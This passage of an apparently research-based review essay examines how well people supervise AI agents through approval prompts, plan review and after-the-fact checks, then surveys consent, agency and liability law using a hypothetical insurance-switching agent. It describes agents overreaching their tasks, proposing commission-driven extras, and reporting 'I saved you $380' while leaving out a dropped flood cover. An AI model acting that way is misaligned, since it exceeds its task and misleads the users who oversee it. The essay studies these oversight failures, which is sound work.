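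Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, but part of the decline could arise because people who click "Allow" quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt more often than careful people do. The announcement also doesn't say how the researchers chose when to plant the command.

To calculate the approval ratio, we would need to know how often the same testers approved harmless commands, preferably at the same points in their sessions, but Anthropic doesn't report this. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands and can't have approved more than 100% of the harmless ones, so their ratio was at most 1.16. It was at most about 1.2 early in a session and at most about 1.05 after 50 prompts, when whether a command was dangerous made very little difference to whether they approved it.

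The missing figure matters even more for the automated reviewer, because a reviewer that blocked everything would have stopped all 1,053 commands. A fair comparison requires the automated reviewer's false-alarm rate on the same task.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have reasonably assumed that nothing could go wrong, as some people did in the laboratory studies of browser warnings. They were also professionals with a paid task to finish, and nothing in the announcement suggests that they resembled non-experts such as a retired man buying insurance. Anthropic was again evaluating its own product. Still, even if people caught dangerous commands three times as often in ordinary work, they would miss more than half of them.

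People do much better when they expect danger. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports results from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Across 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about a third of the threats, but threats made up 34% of the commands and players knew to look for them. Even so, 7% of players approved everything. A blog post about a game is weak evidence, and the commands differed from Anthropic's, but the contrast suggests that experiments with many bad requests will make approval look more reliable than it is in daily life, where bad requests are rare. That applies to Yan's experiment, in which 39% of the actions were overreach.

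### Does approving an extra action authorize it?

If the assistant offers to buy a $25 lounge pass and a woman reads the offer and clicks "Allow", the assistant doesn't seem to have overreached. She has authorized the purchase even though she never asked for it, just as a diner who says yes to dessert has ordered it. She knew that she was being asked, how to refuse, and what she was agreeing to, which is all that Millum and Bromwich require. If this is right, the 40% approval rate may just show that some people liked the suggestions, and it doesn't measure a failure of protection.

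Much of this objection is correct. Yan judges an action by whether the task required it and by whether the person wants the assistant to do that kind of thing automatically, after asking or never. These standards can conflict. Booking the airport ride was part of the task, but someone might still want to be asked before the assistant spends $35. Someone facing a long wait might be glad of the lounge pass, even though it was outside the task. The label "overreach" depends only on the task, so people may have wanted some of the extra actions they approved. If they did, the approval ratio of 2.3 is too low, because it counts those approvals as mistakes.

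However, many of the approvals contradict what the same people had just said they wanted. Before the simulated day, Yan had asked them, for example, whether an assistant should read private messages that they hadn't asked it to touch. In the standing-rules group, 56 of the overreach prompts concerned an action that the person had answered "never" to. They approved 24 of these (43%), and 17 of the 35 people did so at least once. Some may have had a good reason to change their minds once they saw the actual case, but they had rejected nearly the same action only minutes before, and at least some of them probably clicked without carefully reconsidering.

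A genuine approval also covers only the action the user approved, which may be less than a developer wants. The woman who accepts a lounge pass has authorized one purchase. She hasn't asked for an assistant that proposes extras, or made lounge passes part of tomorrow's task. A user who approves an extra also can't consent for other people, such as those who wrote the private messages.

The number of approvals also depends on how often the agent asks. In the group with prompts for everything, people accepted an average of 2.8 of the seven extras. If the agent had proposed fourteen, people would probably have accepted more, even though they wanted the same things. An agent that earned a commission on each extra would have a reason to keep asking. So a developer can reasonably treat a clear approval as authority for the action described, but shouldn't treat many approvals as proof that the agent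 stays within its task.

So the retired man can authorize a switch he never had in mind. If he reads that he will lose flood cover, understands it and clicks "Allow", he has given permission even though he only asked for lower bills. But if he would have clicked "Allow" whatever the prompt contained, the software's record of his permission is very little evidence that he meant to give up the cover.

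Researchers can separate the extra actions people wanted from those they didn't by asking them afterwards. The final screen in Yan's experiment listed the actions that had gone ahead, and participants marked each one as fine, not what they wanted or not sure. A ratio based on answers like these would measure wanted actions more directly, though people may defend a choice because they have already made it.

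### Prompts that show consequences

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* varied what the prompt shows. Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which would have broken a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent asks to send the auditor a file it built from the raw invoices. The file name and the recipient both look fine.

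Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt, with 20 people per kind. The last column is calculated from the approvals.

| What the prompt showed | Legitimate requests approved | Forbidden requests approved | Comprehension | Median time | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 91.7% | 55.0% | 57.1% | 16 seconds | 1.7 |
| The exact tool, file and recipient as well | 90.0% | 43.3% | 67.9% | 23 seconds | 2.1 |
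| The user's restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 87.5% | 32.5% | 76.7% | 39 seconds | 2.7 |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated above the buttons | 85.8% | 24.2% | 81.7% | 33 seconds | 3.6 |

The ratio more than doubled from the barest prompt to the best one, a larger improvement than most of the medical interventions achieved in comprehension. Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. The extra benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, volunteers who saw the consequence stated approved 7.9 percentage points fewer forbidden requests than those with the log, but the plausible range is from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

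The better prompts took more time and effort. People took twice as long to decide with the stated consequence as with the short description, and they rated the work as much more demanding (43 versus 27 on a standard workload scale). At the median times, fifty requests a day would take about 28 minutes instead of 14.

Stating the consequence also did not help in the hardest cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the stated consequence. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

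The design is useful for agents that explain their own requests, because the statement comes from a separate record of what the agent did rather than from the agent's own account. However, the volunteers saw only correct statements. In a separate test without people, the monitoring software behind the prompt flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported that it lacked evidence for the other six. If the software misses a violation, a person may trust its reassuring summary more than they would have trusted a bare file name.

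In the insurance case, a prompt of this kind would show the man's original request beside the result, perhaps as "You asked for lower bills. From tonight, nobody will pay for flood damage to your house." No experiment has tested that wording.

### Reviewing plans

Programmers reject many of the plans they see, but that doesn't show that people can pick out the bad ones.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment with 248 people recruited online. In a simulation, an AI agent planned six everyday tasks, including a credit card payment, a television repair and a flight booking. Three of the six plans had flaws. About half the participants could edit the plans, and all of them said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result.

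Among people who couldn't edit the plans, an average of 87% trusted the sound plans and 87% trusted the flawed ones, a ratio of 1.0. We calculated these shares from He and colleagues' figures for how often people's trust was justified. Saying you trust a plan isn't quite the same as approving it, but approvals based on that trust would not have distinguished sound plans from flawed ones. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

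Some of the flaws were very hard for a layperson to see. In one job, the user wanted two currency exchanges, and the plan put both into a single step. The agent then carried out only one. Because the plan listed both exchanges, nobody without technical knowledge could have been expected to predict this. People might be better at spotting a plan that aims at the wrong thing, such as an insurance policy without flood cover, provided that the plan mentions the missing cover.

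Editing helped a little with the currency plan. None of the people who left it alone got the right result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it. But people also damaged plans that had been perfect, and average plan quality fell slightly. Overall, the agent completed 54% of the jobs correctly without human involvement, and 56% when people could edit the plan and correct each step. Agents have become much more capable since then, so people have fewer flaws to find, and the remaining ones are probably harder to spot.

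A smaller experiment gives some support to supervising agents through plans. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites in four ways. Problematic actions occurred less often when supervision was based on a plan, but people with plans were not correspondingly better at stopping a problematic action once it was visible. Plans may therefore help mainly by steering the agent early. People's interventions also depended partly on whether a risky moment looked like one that needed a decision.

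### Watching an agent and checking its work

A person could watch the agent or check its actions afterward instead of approving them in advance. This only works for actions that someone can still undo, and the evidence that people do it well is mixed.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports studies of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology company gave the agent tasks and followed its steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In 10 of 12 attempts, the person and the agent together reached a wrong answer.

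For the last of their three studies, the researchers designed a new display that listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed, with links to the evidence. Twelve people used both the old and new displays to judge finished tasks, and half of the agent's answers were wrong.

People judged 72.9% of the answers correctly with the old display and 77.1% with the new one. The detailed figures imply that this small gain came entirely from accepting more good answers, not from catching more errors. People wrongly rejected two good answers with the old display and none with the new one, but they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The approval ratio (good answers accepted per wrong answer accepted) was therefore about 2.0 with the old display and 2.2 with the new one.

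People found errors faster with the new display, taking an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were also more confident about it (4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6). Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that this was partly because the display put a green tick beside every requirement that the agent rated as met. The study had only twelve participants, all employees of one company who were used to AI agents, and laypeople would probably not do better.

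Four minutes per check is also a long time for routine errands. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that following an agent too closely made the user "more of a maintainer of AI".

Supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people completed eight web tasks alone and supervised an agent on eight others. They were generally better at avoiding manipulative page designs when they supervised, though their attention also narrowed. Part of the improvement may have come from the agent itself. The experiment also counted people as approving the agent's actions if they let the recording play on. In a real product, that rule would make it impossible to tell agreement from inattention.

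*Delegating or Doing?* (2026) tested 73 people on a website-editing program, and some of them could either do a task by hand or give it to an AI assistant. Those who had the choice showed no clear tendency to keep the riskier operations for themselves. About half of the variation in how much they used the assistant came from differences between people. Someone who delegates readily may hand over a risky task, such as dealing with their insurance, as easily as a minor one, such as dealing with their library books.

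## What the law requires people to know before their approval binds them

Judges have long had to decide what effect a signature or a spoken "yes" has when the person who gave it didn't understand what they were approving. They usually decide that question separately from who must pay for the misunderstanding. So the retired man might be bound by his new insurance policy and still have a claim against the company behind his agent.

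### What doctors must disclose

Until the middle of the twentieth century, American patients who hadn't consented to a treatment sued for battery, which means touching someone without permission. *Reimagining Informed Consent* (Koch, 2024) gives the example of a surgeon who amputates the wrong leg. Battery was poorly suited to cases where patients had agreed to an operation without hearing about its risks, since they had permitted the touching. From the late 1950s, courts increasingly treated these cases as negligence and asked whether the doctor had told the patient enough. To win, the patient must also show that the missing information would have changed the decision and that the treatment caused harm.

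Traditionally, doctors only had to tell patients what other doctors in the community customarily told theirs. In 1972, a federal appeals court in Washington rejected that standard in *Canterbury v. Spence*, a case about a surgeon who hadn't told a 19-year-old that a back operation carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. The judges doubted that doctors had any real custom about disclosure and feared that a habit of saying nothing would be mistaken for a custom. They held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant.

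A risk's probability alone doesn't determine whether it is significant. The court cited earlier cases, including one that required disclosure of a 1% chance of hearing loss and another that cleared a doctor who had not disclosed a 1.5% chance of losing an eye. About half of American jurisdictions now use the reasonable-patient standard, according to Koch.

Under the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a doctor must also disclose any risk that the doctor knows, or should know, the particular patient would find significant. Mrs Montgomery had diabetes and faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her doctor didn't tell her because the doctor believed that most women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean. The court treated that belief as evidence that Mrs Montgomery would have asked for one too.

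A standard based on custom would hardly protect an agent's user, because the companies that write approval prompts would also set the custom. The reasonable-person standard would almost certainly require the agent to disclose the flood exclusion. The particular-patient standard could require more of an agent than of a doctor. If the agent reads the man's email, it may have seen him tell his daughter last winter that he was buying sandbags. Missing a detail like that is easier to excuse in a busy doctor than in an agent with access to the man's whole inbox.

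In 2023, the UK Supreme Court left it to doctors' professional judgement to decide which alternative treatments are reasonable. Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023) explains that doctors still can't mention only the treatment they prefer. By analogy, an AI agent choosing among forty insurance policies could discard most of them without comment, but it should mention a slightly more expensive one that keeps flood cover. The analogy is imperfect because there is no established profession of insurance-buying agents whose practice a court could consult.

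### Koch's case for testing comprehension

These standards mostly concern what the doctor said. Under *Canterbury*, a doctor who makes a reasonable effort to explain has done enough, even if the patient doesn't fully grasp it. The judges thought only "the exceptional patient" would be unable to follow a plain explanation at least roughly. The surveys of trial participants suggest the judges were too optimistic.

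The UK Supreme Court came closer to requiring that patients understand. It said the information must be comprehensible, and that doctors don't fulfil their duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" or routinely demanding a signature. It accepted that consultations are short but thought a legal duty would make hurried doctors pause. Patients may still decline to hear about the risks.

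Some American states, by contrast, make it harder for patients to challenge consent they gave on a signed form. In Florida, a properly signed form that meets the statute's requirements creates a presumption that the consent was valid. In Maine and North Carolina, a patient can overturn that presumption only by proving fraud, deception or misrepresentation of a material fact.

Koch proposes that the legal test also require actual comprehension. Doctors would still have to disclose what a reasonable patient needs to know, and also check and record that the patient being treated understood the risks, benefits and alternatives. Patients could waive the requirement in advance. She cites a study of more than 3,500 clinical decisions in which only 9% met the criteria for informed decision-making.

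Under Koch's proposal, a court could ask either whether the patient understood or whether the doctor made sure the patient understood. Koch prefers the first test, because courts could easily reduce the second to the old question of what the doctor said. But the first test could make a doctor liable even after an excellent explanation, if the patient still didn't understand.

It is also hard to prove afterward what someone understood. The *Canterbury* judges refused to let a case depend on an injured patient's later account of what she would have decided, because hindsight and bitterness could distort it. Her account of what she had understood would be no more reliable. Koch proposes assessing understanding when the person decides, though she admits that nobody agrees on how to measure it.

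Koch (2024) adds in *Reforming Informed Consent to Include Comprehension* that her rule would help patients with limited health literacy, who get the least from current disclosures. It would help them if doctors respond by explaining better, but hurt them if doctors turn away people who fail a test. An agent could at least check understanding easily, by asking the flood question before every such switch and saving the answer.

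### Authority before the act, approval afterwards

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under that person's control and for their benefit. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that software, unlike a human agent, doesn't agree to anything. Courts could therefore treat an AI agent as a tool and its clicks as the user's own, or they could apply the rules for human agents. If they treat it as a tool, the user would find it hard to argue that it exceeded his instructions.

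In *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, an opinion piece on European law, Rida (2025) describes an AI agent as a technical means of expressing someone's will, but she also thinks that users are normally bound only by acts within the authority they gave. These positions don't fit together perfectly, though the limit on authority is more useful for consumers.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out the ordinary rules of agency. A principal can give an agent authority in words (express authority) or through conduct and circumstances (implied authority). Implied authority includes whatever is reasonably incidental to the task. If a man tells his AI agent to "cut my household bills", requesting quotes is clearly incidental, but cancelling his flood insurance is much more doubtful.

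He might be bound even if he gave no authority. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, drawn from an influential summary of American law, explains that apparent authority arises when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. An insurer might point out that the agent used the man's account and payment card, which he had given it. The agent's own assurance that it had permission wouldn't be enough.

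None of this requires the principal to understand each act. Someone who gives a broker broad authority accepts deals he hasn't heard about. But under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority only if it reasonably believes the principal wants the act done. Suppose the man replies to the prompt, "Great, same cover for less." A human agent who read that could no longer reasonably believe the man wanted to drop flood cover, even if he then clicked "Allow".

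The law is stricter when someone approves an unauthorized act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification* (2025), a model instruction for American juries, requires a conscious decision to approve, made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events". The California Civil Code's *Section 2314* lets people undo a ratification made without full knowledge of the material facts. The Restatement makes an exception for people who knew they were missing facts and approved anyway, much like patients who waive information.

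This difference is justified. Before an act, the principal can limit the risk by setting boundaries, and outsiders need to be able to rely on those boundaries. Afterwards, the facts are available, and an agent who has overstepped has a motive to leave some out. So if the man's agent switches his insurance without asking and then reports "I saved you $380!", his click on "Great" shouldn't ratify the switch unless he also learned about the flood exclusion.

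### Clicking without reading

Contract law is far more lenient about ignorance. American courts generally enforce online terms if the website gave reasonable notice of them and the user clearly agreed, even if the user didn't read them. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), the court held that people who downloaded a free program weren't bound by the terms, because they would have seen them only by scrolling past the download button.

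The usual justification is that the other party can't see what a customer is thinking and has to rely on the click. *Canterbury* rejected this approach for doctors, because patients depend on their doctors for information in a way that buyers and sellers at arm's length don't depend on each other. The man deals with the insurer at arm's length, but he depends on his agent to tell him what he is buying.

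The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 can bind people to contracts that their software makes without their knowledge. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) reports that 49 American states have adopted it.

Section 10 of the act lets individuals undo some mistakes. For example, a person who orders 11 lamps instead of one from an automated shop can cancel if the shop's system gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The person must also report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The rule is little help with the insurance switch because it covers errors made in dealing with *another* person's electronic agent, and the man misread a prompt from his own. An "Are you sure?" screen might also count as a chance to correct the mistake.

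Here is how the switch would probably come out under American law if he clicked "Allow" thinking that the cover was the same.

| Legal question | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Does the new policy bind him? | Yes, if he or his agent had fair notice of the exclusion |
| Did his agent have actual authority? | Yes, unless it had reason to think he had misread the prompt |
| Could he cancel under section 10? | Probably not |
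| If the agent had acted first, would his later "Great" ratify the switch? | Probably not, while he still didn't know about the exclusion |
| Must the agent's provider compensate him? | Unclear, since the medical duty to disclose hasn't been extended to such companies |

European data law requires more than contract law does. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, consent to data use must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and a pre-ticked box doesn't count. The company must ask in plain language, be able to prove that the person consented, and make consent as easy to withdraw as to give. "Informed" refers mainly to what the company explained, and the company doesn't have to test whether the person understood it. But a standing rule that tells an agent to accept every request for data would probably not count as specific.

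### Should the law rely on disclosure at all?

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that requiring companies and professionals to disclose information rarely improves people's decisions. Most people don't read disclosures, and many who do can't use them. Each disclosure also competes for attention with all the others a person receives. They think lawmakers keep requiring more because it looks helpful and costs the government little. They would rather people get simple advice from experts.

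Koch shares much of this diagnosis. She thinks fear of lawsuits makes doctors disclose too much, which overwhelms patients. But she wants to also require that patients understand what they are told, whereas Ben-Shahar and Schneider would largely give up on mandated disclosure.

Richard Craswell replied in 2013 that disclosure can work even when most customers ignore it. If a minority read the information and shop elsewhere, sellers have a reason to improve their products for everyone. This defence is weaker for an AI agent's prompts, because no other customers read a prompt written only for the man, whereas many could read a published insurance policy. Companies could partly fix this by publishing the standard wording that their agents use.

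Ryan Bubb objected in a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's later book that the failure of long, badly designed disclosures doesn't show that short, well-designed ones must fail. The trials partly support him, since a redesigned consent form and a prompt that stated the consequence both did better than the versions they replaced. But people still approved some forbidden requests, so better disclosure needs to be backed by other safeguards.

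### Limits that work whatever the person understood

A spending cap protects people who haven't read anything, as long as it limits total spending. With a limit of $100 per purchase, an agent could make fifty purchases of $99 and spend $4,950. Permission to spend a total of $400, expiring after a month, limits the loss to $400. Neither limit would have stopped the man's agent from ending his old policy.

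**Cooling-off periods** let people change their minds once they understand what they agreed to. EU consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, or up to 12 months longer if the seller didn't tell them about this right. Since June 2026, sellers have also had to provide an easy way to withdraw on their websites, and the rules cover most insurance sold online. An EU customer in the man's position could cancel the new policy, but his old insurer wouldn't have to take him back. The agent could avoid this problem by keeping both policies for two weeks, which would cost about $58 if the old one cost $1,500 a year.

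A **duty of loyalty** requires an agent to act for the principal's benefit. The principal can consent to a conflict of interest, but Open Casebook's *Stockholder Ratification Doctrine* explains that this consent excuses the agent only if the agent acted in good faith, dealt fairly and disclosed all the material facts it knew *or should have known*. A commission from the new insurer would be one of those facts, and a line about "partner offers" deep in the terms of service probably wouldn't be adequate disclosure. But it is doubtful that the maker of a consumer AI agent owes this duty at all, and lawmakers may have to impose it.

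**Liability for the provider** gives the company a reason to prevent mistakes that its users can't spot. In a case that South and colleagues describe, Air Canada lost after arguing that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. A California law in force since January 2026 stops people who develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The man could be denied that defense too if his agent harmed somebody else.

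Jenkins and colleagues note that the EU's revised product liability rules treat software as a product, so an injured person need not prove that the maker was careless. The rules apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss, so the man would have a much clearer claim if an agent wiped his family photos than if it bought him poor insurance. EU law also bans online platforms from using deceptive designs that seriously impair a user's free choice.

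Existing payment protections may have gaps. US rules limit what people lose through unauthorized debit transfers, often to $50 if they report them quickly. But a transfer generally doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave the card to the person who made it and hadn't told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. It is uncertain how this exception applies to software that holds someone's card details.

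Courts have had little opportunity to decide what a consumer owes when his own AI agent misunderstands him. In the best-known lawsuit about shopping agents, filed in November 2025, Amazon alleged that Perplexity's Comet agent had entered customers' accounts improperly and disguised automated browsing as human activity, which Perplexity disputes. That case concerns a shop's objections to an agent, which may arise even if the customer has understood and approved everything the agent does.

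### Signed proof of what an agent may do

South and colleagues propose a digital credential that an agent would show to a shop, bank or insurer. Its three parts identify the user, identify the agent and list what the user has allowed, and a cryptographic signature links them. An insurer could then rely less on appearances, because it could check that it was dealing with an AI agent, whom the agent represented, and whether that person had authorized this kind of purchase.

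The EU is building something similar into its digital identity wallets. Rida gives the example of a certificate stating that X may buy goods worth up to €100 on behalf of Y. A shop could verify the limit online and refuse an order for €150.

Such a record proves that someone with the user's credentials granted a permission, but not that the user understood it. South and colleagues propose letting people describe their limits in ordinary language, which a model would translate into formal rules for them to review. They acknowledge that users may miss subtle translation errors, especially as the rules get longer. If the man wrote "don't change my cover" and the model translated it as "don't reduce the insured amount", his signature on that rule would be genuine, but the agent could still drop flood protection while keeping the house insured for the same sum.

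The record could even weaken the user's position. An insurer that had checked a valid credential would have a strong argument that it reasonably relied on the credential, and a court might come to treat the signature much as some American states treat a signed consent form. This is a reason to let credentials settle who authorized what, while still letting the user argue that the prompt misled him.

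A more useful record would also include the text he saw, the facts the agent had found, and his answer to the flood question. A court could then judge whether the explanation was fair, and a correct answer would be some evidence that he had understood it. Jenkins and colleagues warn that logs detailed enough to settle disputes can become a form of surveillance. The man's record would contain his address, his claims history and perhaps the email about the sandbags, so somebody would have to decide who may read it and when to delete it.
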